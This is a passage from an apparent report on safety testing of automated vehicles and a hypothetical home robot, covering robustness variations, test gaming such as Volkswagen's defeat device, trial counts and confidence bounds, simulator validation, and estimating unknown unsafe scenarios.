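Adding layers made performance worse again. Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position usually had more effect than changes in appearance or surroundings, but some cars that had otherwise scored well braked substantially less when there were traffic cones beside the road or a parked car on the near side.

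Palao and colleagues compared four vehicles on 20 variations of two basic scenarios, an adult running across the road and a stationary car ahead. The variations included speed bumps, a high-visibility jacket, a dark dress, two people walking together and a target car turned by 45°. For each vehicle, they recorded whether a variation worsened none, fewer than half, more than half or all of the runs. They call the work early and qualitative. It supports their finding that the same small change can affect one car much more than another, but four vehicles are too few to show how common the problem is.

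Vinnova's summary of a related Swedish project, *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*, reports instead that features of the environment had the greatest effect in tests with crossing pedestrians. The results may differ because of the choice of cars, since the project tested three systems, or because it focused on one type of crash. Palao and colleagues consider it too early to rank the two kinds of layer. These results are therefore a poor reason to test perception less thoroughly.

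Lane-keeping systems were generally steadier under moderate changes, but the researchers could not systematically measure how worn lane markings or darkness affected them. At low speeds, some cars had difficulty warning of a passing cyclist before someone opened a door, because a parked vehicle partly hid the cyclist from the rear radar.

### Clothing, weather and glare

Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol does not routinely cover the variation that Kidd and Spivey studied. Laboratories do not run track tests for clothing, rain, fog, dirty sensors or low sun. They may test darkness, headlamp glare, clutter and altered obstructions only if the programme's secretariat asks. Points for all these conditions are based mainly on the carmaker's own evidence.

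Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) describes that evidence. The maker explains how it tested the system in real traffic and supplies at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each layer and each kind of road user. For pedestrians in unusual clothing, this could amount to nine seconds of video. The clips show that the system classified the person correctly, and the maker declares that the braking strategy stays the same. The template sets no minimum detection rates, and makers can leave fields blank if the information is unavailable or commercially sensitive. The aim is to judge whether the maker has made "reasonable and appropriate efforts".

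A conscientious maker will have driven hundreds of thousands of kilometres in rain and darkness, and its records could cover far more situations than any test track. But the maker chooses which clips to provide, and if its system recognized white coats but missed reflective strips, three clips of white coats would not show the failure.

Clothing also counts for little in the score. All the scenarios with a pedestrian crossing straight ahead, by day and by night, share half a point out of 60 for robustness, and clothing is only one of the layers it is split between. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can get a moderate to good rating. They also concede that the programme is "not fully independent" where it relies on makers' data, and call this a transitional measure.

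Their reasons are repeatability, cost and the need to give makers time to adapt. Repeatability is a good reason for leaving low sun and fog out of track tests. The sun moves during a day of testing and shines at different angles in Sweden and Spain, while natural fog rarely has the same density twice. Simulation could help, but Petersson and colleagues warn that it would need detailed models of how real sensors respond, which developers are still working on.

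Clothing seems the best candidate for moving to the track early. Repeatability is a weak reason for leaving it out, because a jacket looks the same in every laboratory, and the pilot research had already put a dummy in one. Cost is a more plausible reason, since the frontal-collision programme already needs up to about 130 track tests per car before any reruns, but a layer such as clothing mostly replaces a standard test instead of adding one. If laboratories treated clothing like the dummy's walking speed, they would run extra tests only when a car failed.

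Because the introduction is phased, makers know what is coming, and laboratories can find out which variations they can reproduce before many points depend on them. Layers for low-speed collisions are due in 2029, and Palao and colleagues expect robustness to carry more weight in future updates. *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 2 (VERDAS 2)* lists cyclist scenarios intended for 2029, and *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 3 (VERDAS 3)* describes work on physical and virtual methods that runs until December 2027, both from Vinnova. For now, buyers have no independent result for how most cars react to a road worker's clothing.

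### Building to the test

Volkswagen is the best-known case of deliberate cheating. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It turned the emission controls fully on in the laboratory and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

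Laboratory emissions tests were easy to cheat because they were so repeatable. The car follows a published pattern of speeds while its steering wheel stays still, which almost never happens on a road, so its software can recognize the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In 2017 the EU added a road test for new models. It initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later about 1.5 times, partly because portable equipment is less accurate.

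Narrow optimization is more common and needs no dishonesty. Suppose the maker of the home robot knows that laboratories use a beige, 75 cm long dummy that always crawls in from the left. Its engineers buy the same dummy, add pictures of it to the training images and release the version of the model that detects it most reliably. Each step is sensible, but the robot may be better at recognizing the dummy than children. A learned model could also pick up features of the test room without anyone intending it.

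Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem overfitting. *Homologation Tests Protocols & Strategy*, a report by Regnier, Piperno and colleagues from a French project on approving AI-based vehicles, lists "AI overfitting tests" among its keywords, along with repeatability and robustness tests. Palao and colleagues say that evidence from the development of the 2026 rules confirmed that makers can optimize crash-avoidance systems for a narrow set of tests without making them equally robust outside those tests.

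Three remedies address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from a published list | Preparing only for the few cases the laboratory will run | The maker rehearses the whole list |
| Undisclosed tests | Rehearsing the exact case | Nobody outside can check the test for mistakes, and details leak once laboratories use it |
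| Testing products bought in shops | Sending the laboratory a specially prepared sample | Every unit on sale has the same narrow design or cheating software |

Euro NCAP relies heavily on random selection. Its catalogue contains 24 layouts with clutter, obstructions or headlamp glare, and a maker could rebuild all of them on its own track to rehearse. Even that would be useful, because a car that handles 24 arrangements of posts, bins and parked vehicles can probably handle others too. A longer list makes rehearsal more expensive relative to building a better system, so makers have less reason to rehearse.

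Undisclosed tests go further, but a maker can reasonably object if its product fails a requirement it was never told about. The committee can avoid this by publishing the requirement and keeping only the details of the test secret. For example, it could state that the robot must stop for a child whatever the child is wearing, but not reveal which outfit the test will use. After the test, it should publish the outfit too, so that the maker can investigate and another laboratory can repeat the result. Each case can therefore be used as an undisclosed test only once, and the committee has to keep inventing new ones.

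Household robots are cheap enough for testers to buy in shops, and testing a shop-bought unit catches a maker that sends in one with hand-picked sensors. This check would not have caught Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, because the cars in showrooms had the same software as the cars sent for testing. Investigators had to change the test conditions to find it.

Random selection can also be unfair to competing robots. If one is tested with a bright jumper and another with a patterned blanket, the second has the harder test. The simplest solution is to make one random draw for all the robots tested in a given period and keep the result secret until the last robot has finished.

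### A baseline and variations for the home robot

The same approach could work for the robot in the flat. In the baseline test, the fully loaded robot drives at top speed across a plain floor under a ceiling lamp. A child-sized dummy comes into view ahead and crawls towards it at the child's usual speed, and the robot must stop before they touch. The distance between them when the dummy appears determines how long the robot can take to begin braking.

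| Gap when the dummy appears | Longest delay before braking |
|---|---|
| 60 cm (extended range) | 0.4 seconds |
| 1 m | 0.9 seconds |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 seconds |
| 2 m | 2.2 seconds |

The robot normally needs 0.3 seconds, so it passes at all four distances. Suppose a hooded towel over the dummy's head adds half a second to the time the camera model needs. The robot still passes at 1 m and beyond, but it fails at 60 cm. If the laboratory tried the towel only at 2 m, it would see no effect. The laboratory therefore needs to include the shortest distances when it tests variations, where the pilot research on cars also found the most trouble.

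The variations need exact settings. These could be some of them:

| Variation | Setting that another laboratory can copy |
|---|---|
| Low sun | Lamp of stated brightness, 10° above the horizontal, shining into the cameras |
| Night light | 1 lux at floor level |
| Covering | A listed towel or blanket, laid over the dummy along marked lines |
| Clutter | Listed toys and laundry at marked points on the floor |
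| Dirty lenses | A film that blurs the image by a stated amount |
| Child's path | 20° to either side of the baseline path |

Euro NCAP's reasons for relying on manufacturers' data mostly do not apply here. An indoor laboratory has no weather, testers can black out the windows and use a lamp to simulate the sun, and a collision at walking pace will not destroy the dummy. The committee could therefore require a physical test of every variation in the table.

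The baseline has 12 cases, combining four gaps with three postures (crawling, sitting and lying flat). The laboratory runs all of them, then draws three variations and runs the 12 cases again with each. At ten minutes per run, the 48 runs take one eight-hour day, not counting repeats. One variation could come from the published table. The second could use a published type with an undisclosed setting, such as a towel with an unfamiliar pattern. The third could be entirely new, and the committee would add it to the table afterwards.

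Small errors in the set-up matter most at 60 cm. If the dummy appears 5 cm too early or too late, the permitted delay ranges from 0.34 to 0.47 seconds, so a robot that needs 0.4 seconds could pass in one laboratory and fail in another. Before the protocol takes effect, several laboratories should run the same robot through the same draw. If their results match in the baseline test but not in the blanket test, the instructions for laying the blanket are too vague.

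The robot should have to avoid contact in every variation drawn, so the committee should not copy the 80/10/10 split. Under those weights, a robot that ran into every child in a towel could still score 90 out of 100. That may be tolerable in a rating that helps people compare cars, but not in a test that decides whether a product may be sold. The robot could drive more slowly in poor light to meet this requirement, since some loss of convenience is acceptable.

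The laboratory should also run tests without a child. A robot that stopped for every sock would pass all the tests above, but its owners would soon look for a way to switch off the stopping function. Euro NCAP similarly requires makers of cars whose automatic braking cuts their speed by more than 35 km/h to show that the cars rarely brake without cause. The laboratory could put a single sock in the robot's path and check that it carries on. If the obstacle is a heap of laundry big enough to hide a child, the robot should instead drive around it slowly.

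The laboratory should record the settings and film every run. If a maker disputes a failure, a second laboratory can then set up the same towel, lamp and gap and test another robot from the same shop.

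## How many trials does a pass need, and what does it prove?

A home robot that passes all 48 runs of the one-day test described above could still be far too dangerous to sell. A robot that misses the dummy in 1 run out of 100 has a 62% chance of passing all 48. The permitted miss rate worked out earlier is 1 in 5,000 encounters, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 15,000 trials without a miss.

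### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose the robot fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, which means that the result of one trial does not change the chance of failure in another. The chance of passing *n* trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a certain failure rate would make such a clean record very unlikely, the record is good evidence that the real rate is lower. By convention, "very unlikely" usually means 5%, so the borderline is where

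(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the borderline failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, a laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the product fails in less than about 1% of trials.

If the committee allows one failure, the chance of either no failures or one has to be 5%:

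(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Highest failure rate | Trials with no failure | Trials with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.98% (home robot) | 1 in 5,000 | about 15,000 | about 23,700 |

Allowing one miss takes 58% more trials, but the maker of a good robot may prefer it. A robot that misses the child once in 50,000 encounters is ten times better than it needs to be, yet it has only a 74% chance of completing 15,000 trials without a miss, compared with a 92% chance of completing 23,700 trials with at most one. The committee has to choose the rule before testing starts, because a laboratory that switches to the one-miss rule after seeing a miss gives bad robots an extra chance to pass.

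The 95% means that a robot exactly at the limit of 1 in 5,000 would pass the 15,000-trial test once in 20 attempts, and a worse robot less often. It does not mean that 95% of the robots that pass are safe enough, because if a laboratory received only bad robots, every robot that passed would be bad.

### More than a year in the laboratory

At 48 runs a day, the laboratory would need about 312 working days to complete 15,000 trials. In real homes, where the robot meets the child once a day, 100 families would need about five months. The maker would probably want to update the software before either set of trials was finished.

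Most robotics studies report success rates from far fewer trials, such as 20 to 40, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Even with no failures, 20 trials would show only that the failure rate is below 14%, and 40 trials that it is below 7%. The 48 runs in the one-day test could show only that it is below 6%, a limit 300 times the permitted miss rate. That test is useful for finding weaknesses, but it cannot show that the robot meets the target.

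The maker can reduce the number of trials by making a miss less harmful. In the earlier calculation, closed cups and a lower speed near children raised the permitted miss rate to 1 in 500. Showing that the product meets that rate takes about 1,500 trials without a miss, or a little over six weeks in the laboratory.

### How 15,000 clean trials can prove much less

A laboratory that has to run 15,000 trials could build 300 scenes and run each one 50 times. But if the camera model gives the same answer every time it sees the same scene, the repeats add nothing, and the laboratory has only 300 independent trials and a limit of 1% instead of 0.02%. In practice the repeats add something, because robot trials with the same starting position can end differently after small changes in lighting or placement, as Badithela and colleagues observe. To judge how much they add, the laboratory could compare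 the gap left when the robot stops. If that gap varies widely between scenes but hardly at all between repeats of the same scene, the repeats add little. Using a single robot for all the trials causes a similar problem, since its cameras may be better aligned than those of other units.

Even fully independent trials measure the failure rate only for the mix of conditions in the test. The child in the earlier example lies under a blanket in the robot's path once every five years, or in 1 encounter out of 1,825. If the robot always misses a child under a blanket, those encounters alone give it a miss rate of 0.00055, nearly three times the permitted rate. A laboratory that always leaves its dummy uncovered could run 15,000 trials without a miss and not discover the problem. If the laboratory instead drew 15,000 encounters at random from real homes, about eight would involve a blanket, and the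 robot would almost certainly fail.

Drawing at random from real use is difficult, though, because somebody first has to record that use. Badithela and colleagues needed a random sample of the objects a robot arm might pick up, but no suitable large collection existed, so they used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, as an approximation. The committee would face the same problem with children, floors and blankets, and its 95% confidence would not account for any difference between its approximation and real use.

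Retesting also invalidates the calculation. A robot at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one series of 15,000 trials, but a 40% chance of passing at least one series out of ten. If the maker shows the committee only the successful series, the certificate is very weak evidence of safety. The committee can allow a second attempt without raising the overall 5% chance if it requires about 18,400 clean trials in each of the two attempts. It also needs a record of every attempt, including those at other laboratories.

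A more innocent kind of retesting happens when the robot fails to detect the dummy in trial 9,000. The engineers find the cause, retrain the camera model, check that it now handles that scene and continue with trial 9,001. They are right to fix the fault, but the count for this calculation has to restart from zero, because the first 9,000 trials tested a different model and the retrained one may be worse at something else.

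### RAND's 275 million miles

The same formula works with miles instead of encounters. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organization RAND, used it to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. The US traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

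That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars had some fatal crashes, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If their death rate were 20% lower than human drivers', testers would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before they released the cars.

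Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. Detecting a 20% lower injury rate would take 161 million miles by the same method. When the report came out, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now driven enough miles for the injury comparison but not for the one on deaths.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

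Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its own safety data. IIHS, which ran the clothing tests, independently analyzed an earlier period. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years.

| Who did the analysis | Period | Driverless miles | Crashes per mile compared with human drivers |
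|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Up to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer with any injury; 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |
| Teoh and colleagues for IIHS | 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | 68% fewer that a person would normally report to the police; 81% fewer with any injury |

Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is small, but chance alone cannot explain a difference this large. Even at the top of the count's 95% confidence range, about 9 crashes, the reduction would be roughly 85%.

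At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had no deaths over that distance, there would be just under 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes statistically, and it does not report them separately.

The IIHS analysis is independent, but it relies on mileage supplied by Waymo and crash reports that companies write for the US road safety regulator. The researchers read these reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin,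 where the sample was small.

Neither comparison covers all driving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways during the IIHS study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. An empty car also has nobody inside to injure, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Waymo has a good answer to the problem of empty cars. It says that airbags go off whether or not anybody is in its car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off also fell by 82%.

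### Why this evidence comes too late for a first sale

All these miles come from a service already operating on public roads, so they could not have helped anyone decide whether to allow the first driverless trip. They also combine many versions of the software and therefore do not show how safe the newest one is. Waymo describes the comparison as a check after deployment, and uses other methods to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

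A popular home robot would produce evidence much faster than a driverless car. If all 100,000 robots were in homes with a one-year-old, they would accumulate 15,000 encounters in less than four hours. But if their miss rate were 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 5,000, there would be about 200 misses and two serious injuries on the first day, and about 730 serious injuries after a year, compared with 73 at the permitted rate.

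There is an argument for accepting some of this uncertainty with cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that cars allowed on the road early might improve faster and save more lives overall, though an early crash could turn the public against them. The argument is weak for a robot that carries laundry, because the robot would replace a parent doing a task that rarely causes deaths.

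Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies between testing and widespread use. In a pilot of the home robot, 100 families could use it for five months while an adult stays close enough to stop it. The adult's presence would change what the child does, so the pilot would not exactly match ordinary use, but it would include blankets, visitors and low sun about as often as they normally occur.

### Testing rare events more often than they happen

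Random trials spend most of their time on easy encounters. Testers can instead stage dangerous ones much more often than they occur, then correct for this in the calculation. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. Each miss counts in proportion to how common its conditions are in real use, relative to how common they were in the tests:

estimated miss rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *y*ᵢ × *r*(*x*ᵢ) / *t*(*x*ᵢ).

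Here *n* is the number of trials, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the robot missed the child in trial *i* and 0 otherwise. The conditions in that trial are *x*ᵢ, *r* is their probability in real use, and *t* is their probability in the tests.

Suppose the child is under a blanket in 1 in 2,000 encounters, and the laboratory simulates 2,000 encounters, half of them with a blanket.

| Encounter | Share in real use | Share in tests | Weight | Runs | Misses | Weighted misses |
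|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child under a blanket | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Any other | 0.9995 | 0.5 | 1.999 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The robot missed the child in 5% of the runs, but the estimated miss rate in real use is 0.1 / 2,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000, which is within the permitted rate. The laboratory would have had to run about 2 million randomly drawn encounters to see 100 such misses.

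The saving applies only to the danger the testers already knew about. A single miss in the other 1,000 runs would have added 0.001 to the estimate, five times the permitted rate. Blankets account for 0.00005 of the permitted rate, which leaves 0.00015 for all other encounters. Showing that the miss rate from those encounters is below 0.00015 takes about 20,000 runs without a miss, or five nights on a computer that can finish 4,050 runs overnight.

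The result also depends on how often the child is under a blanket. If that happens in 1 of every 200 encounters, the estimate rises tenfold to 0.0005 and the robot fails. Home recordings capture so few of these events that the laboratory's figure could be far from the true rate. Weighting also cannot correct for situations that are missing from the tests because nobody thought of them.

In a related approach, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of a driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about the crashes people have, but not about new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause, since those do not appear in human crash records.

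### When to believe a simulator

A simulator can report failures that don't happen in reality (false alarms) or miss failures that do (false confidence), according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026). False alarms waste engineers' time, and false confidence could let a dangerous robot go on sale.

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving tests. Nearly all reported some validation or measurement, but only 61 used more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with safety outcomes. They warn that making a simulator more realistic does not by itself show that its results match those of physical tests. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on artificial rain for testing car sensors, examines whether testers can measure the difference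 from real conditions and whether that difference changes the test's conclusions. Simulated sunlight could look convincing to an engineer and still affect the robot's camera model differently from real sunlight.

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same scenes in it and in reality, then compare the verdicts. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) did this for AI models that describe what is inside a car. It recreated 53 simulated scenes in a real vehicle, using objects such as a phone, a drink can and a baby seat. This took up to six hours, and the simulated and real results agreed 89% of the time. The paper recommends simulation for early-stage validation, and 89% agreement is probably good enough for that, but it is not good enough to show that a robot misses a child in only 0.02% of encounters.

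A high overall agreement rate can also mislead. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a driving simulator with a more detailed one and found that they agreed mainly on scenarios without a failure. When they disagreed, the less detailed simulator more often missed a failure that the other had found. Both were simulators, so the result does not show how well either matches real driving, but the same pattern could easily occur between a simulator and a real robot. Suppose a laboratory tests a robot on 1,000 scenes, each in simulation and in reality. The robot passes 980 in both, fails 5 in both, and fails 15 only in reality. The agreement rate is 98.5%, yet the simulator missed three-quarters of the real failures.

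A committee should therefore ask what share of real failures the simulator reproduces. *SimVerity* (2026), which studies whether a simulator's verdict holds in physical deployment, measures agreement separately for each property and checks predictions on cases set aside for that check. The formula for clean trials also applies here. If the simulator reproduces all of 59 randomly chosen real failures, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that it reproduces at least 95% of failures of that kind.

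Collecting 59 real failures is the hard part, because at 1 miss in 5,000 encounters it would take almost 300,000 encounters. The laboratory would have to use very difficult scenes or an earlier, worse version of the robot to produce failures more often, and those failures might have different causes from the rare ones that matter.

Badithela and colleagues show how to correct the results of an imperfect simulator. They average the results of many simulations, then add the average difference (the real result minus the simulated one) from a smaller set of paired trials. For example, suppose the robot misses the dummy in 2% of a large number of difficult simulated encounters. In 200 paired trials, the real robot misses it 10 times and the simulated one 4 times. The correction is (10 − 4) / 200, or 3 percentage points, so the estimated miss rate for the real robot is 5%.

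The method was tested on a robot arm that picked up objects, using 60 paired trials and hundreds of extra simulations. It reduced the number of physical trials needed for an equally precise estimate by 20% to 25% when simulated and real scores were moderately or strongly correlated, but gave no reduction when the correlation was close to zero. Going from 5,000 simulations to 50,000 helped little, because the remaining uncertainty came from the paired trials.

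This limit is more serious for rare failures. If the simulated robot never misses the child and the real robot matches it in 200 paired trials, the real miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Lowering that upper bound to 0.02% takes 15,000 paired trials, the same number of physical runs as without a simulator.

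## Why can unsafe situations not all be listed in advance?

Simulations and staged tests include only the situations somebody has put into them. In the earlier example, the committee could not test blankets until a parent mentioned that the child likes to crawl under them. The committee could find more such situations by holding more meetings, but it would never find them all, because combinations multiply faster than anyone can list them, there are many rare situations, some hazards depend on customs or meanings the committee doesn't share, and people change their behaviour once they live with the product. Some of these obstacles are much more serious than others.

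### Combinations and rare events

If *n* features can each be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ kinds of scenario, as *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) calculates for recorded test drives. Twenty such features in a flat give more than a million. The number of combinations matters only if a product can fail in one combination and work in all the neighbouring ones, as a learned camera model can. Otherwise, a few trials can cover many combinations, just as two trials covered every water level for the kettle.

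Rare events are a harder problem. Koopman (2018), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates it with two imaginary cases. In both, a driverless car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

| Kinds of surprise | How often each kind occurs | What the test reveals | Average distance between surprises after fixes |
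|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Every 100 million miles | Every kind, about 10 times each | With luck, no surprises remain |
| 100,000 | Every 100 billion miles | About 1% of the kinds | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, the developers fix about 1,000 problems and the car is hardly any safer. Each kind of surprise is very rare, but surprises overall are as common as in the first case.

Nobody knows beforehand which case a product resembles, but its test record provides some evidence. The list of unsafe situations is probably short if the same failures keep recurring and long if almost every failure is new. The calculation also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of failure. Retraining a camera model on images of children under striped blankets will probably also help it recognize children under spotted blankets, so real progress may be faster than calculated. Waymo's low injury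 rate shows that a product can do well without a complete list.

### Customs and meanings

In February 2015, four firefighters in Changwon, South Korea, freed a 52-year-old woman from her robot vacuum cleaner. According to CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015), she had lain down on the floor for a nap while it was running, and it had sucked in her hair. She couldn't switch it off, so she called the emergency services. She lost some hair but was otherwise fine.

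Many middle-aged and older Koreans prefer to rest on the floor, and Western beds became widely available in Korea only in the 1990s. A committee whose members all sleep in beds might list a person on the floor only as someone who has fallen. A Korean member could quickly correct that mistake. Differences in custom are therefore mainly a reason to widen the committee, although no committee can include someone from every kind of household.

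Other hazards depend on why people put an object where it is. Suppose the parents push a laundry basket across the kitchen doorway to keep the child away from a hot oven. The home robot, whose job is to carry laundry, takes the basket away. It has identified the basket correctly and touched nobody, so it would pass every test described so far. The committee can add this case once somebody mentions it, but next week the same basket may be holding a door open or covering a wet patch. People invent such uses on the spot, so testers have no range of values to vary.

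### People who adapt to the product

The child who makes a game of stopping the robot is one example of people adapting. Parents also adapt, by relaxing more as the robot performs better. Suppose that at first they pick the child up on nine of every ten occasions when the robot approaches, but after a year without an accident they do so on only five. The robot now has to avoid the child on five occasions instead of one, so collisions rise fivefold even though it fails to avoid the child at the same rate as before.

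Strangers also adapt to a product's behavior. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses by January 2026, and Education Week (2026) reports that the district urged its bus drivers to use extra caution. This is sensible, but it means the cars now encounter bus drivers who behave differently from those in earlier recordings.

Wider committees and better simulations can reduce the other obstacles, but they help much less with this one, because the behaviour does not exist until people use the product. Long home trials can reveal some of it, though families in a trial may stay more alert than ordinary owners.

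### Mistakes that people would not make

Committees tend to list conditions that people find difficult, such as fog and darkness, but learned systems also fail in conditions that people find easy. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of somebody walking down the street with a disco ball. A newly qualified teenage driver would see a person carrying something odd, but a learned system may never have seen anything similar. Such failures have also been measured. The reflective strips that help human drivers recognize pedestrians caused two cars' braking systems to fail.

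A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how serious such a mistake can be. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her 6 m. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and made the car pull out of traffic instead of staying still.

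*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but after the collision the software neither classified nor tracked them. Developers had apparently not trained it on pictures of legs sticking out from under the car (Koopman, 2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*). The investigators accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

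Some Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a crash will throw a pedestrian into another lane, and Cruise's figures support this. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the company estimated that, without the software fix, its cars might have had a similar crash that caused serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about 3 to 27 such crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo has driven. Someone could have listed this scenario in advance, but engineers are unlikely to test a scenario they think is absurd.

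### ISO 21448 and the unknown unsafe scenarios

The investigators found no hardware or software fault in Cruise's car, but its design wasn't good enough for the situation. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers this kind of problem, which ISO (2022) calls a "functional insufficiency". The insufficiency can be in the specification of what the vehicle should do or in how well its systems do it.

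The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. It does not apply to household robots, but its categories fit the home robot well.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A child crawls across a bare floor in good light, and the robot stops | A visitor's dog lies in the robot's path. Nobody thought of dogs, but the robot stops |
| Unsafe | A child lies flat, below the laser beam, and the camera model often misses it | A child crawls under a blanket, before any parent has mentioned this to the committee |

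Developers make known unsafe scenarios safe by improving the design or restricting its use. They also search for unknown unsafe scenarios to deal with them in the same way. They can never show that none are left, so the standard has a more modest aim. ASAM, an association that develops automotive standards, describes this aim in *Automotive Industry Insights* as showing that the vehicle is safe in known scenarios and sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones. The remaining risk from unknown scenarios must meet the developer's acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence", according to the standard as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024).

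ISO 21448 therefore calls for a low probability of meeting an unknown danger, which is much more realistic than a complete list. But developers then have the awkward task of estimating how often something will happen without knowing what it is.

### Estimating how much nobody has seen

A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War can help. Suppose researchers record 10,000 encounters between home robots and children, sort them into kinds, and find that 40 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is that

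40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

of future encounters will be of a kind that is not in the record.

To see why, imagine removing one encounter from the record at random and asking whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. It is missing only if the removed encounter was one of the 40, which has a probability of 0.4%. The next real encounter is in almost the same position. More formally, if kind *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected share of future encounters whose kind is missing from *n* records is

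Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ,

while the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is

Σ *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing the second sum by *n* gives almost exactly the first.

The estimate assumes that the recorded encounters are independent and that future encounters come from the same mix, and neither is quite true. *Forking* (2026), a study of language models, compared the estimate with the actual share of new word sequences in text, where words are not independent. The estimate was 86% to 94% of the true figure. An error of that size would matter little here, since correcting it would raise 0.4% to less than 0.5%.

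Recordings from homes could mislead much more. If one family puts its child in a wheeled baby walker every day, walkers may appear 100 times in the record and so not count among the 40, even though the other 99 homes have never had one. Researchers can correct for this by counting homes instead of appearances. If 30 kinds of situation each appeared in only one of the 100 homes, the next home will add about 0.3 new kinds on average.

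The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide encounters into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied the idea to motion-sensor recordings of two people. Classifying the recordings by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The share of recordings in poorly represented kinds also rose, although the data were the same. For the home robot, "child present" is too broad a kind to reveal anything, while a separate kind for every blanket pattern would make almost every encounter new. The right level of detail depends on which differences affect the camera model, and that is often unknown.

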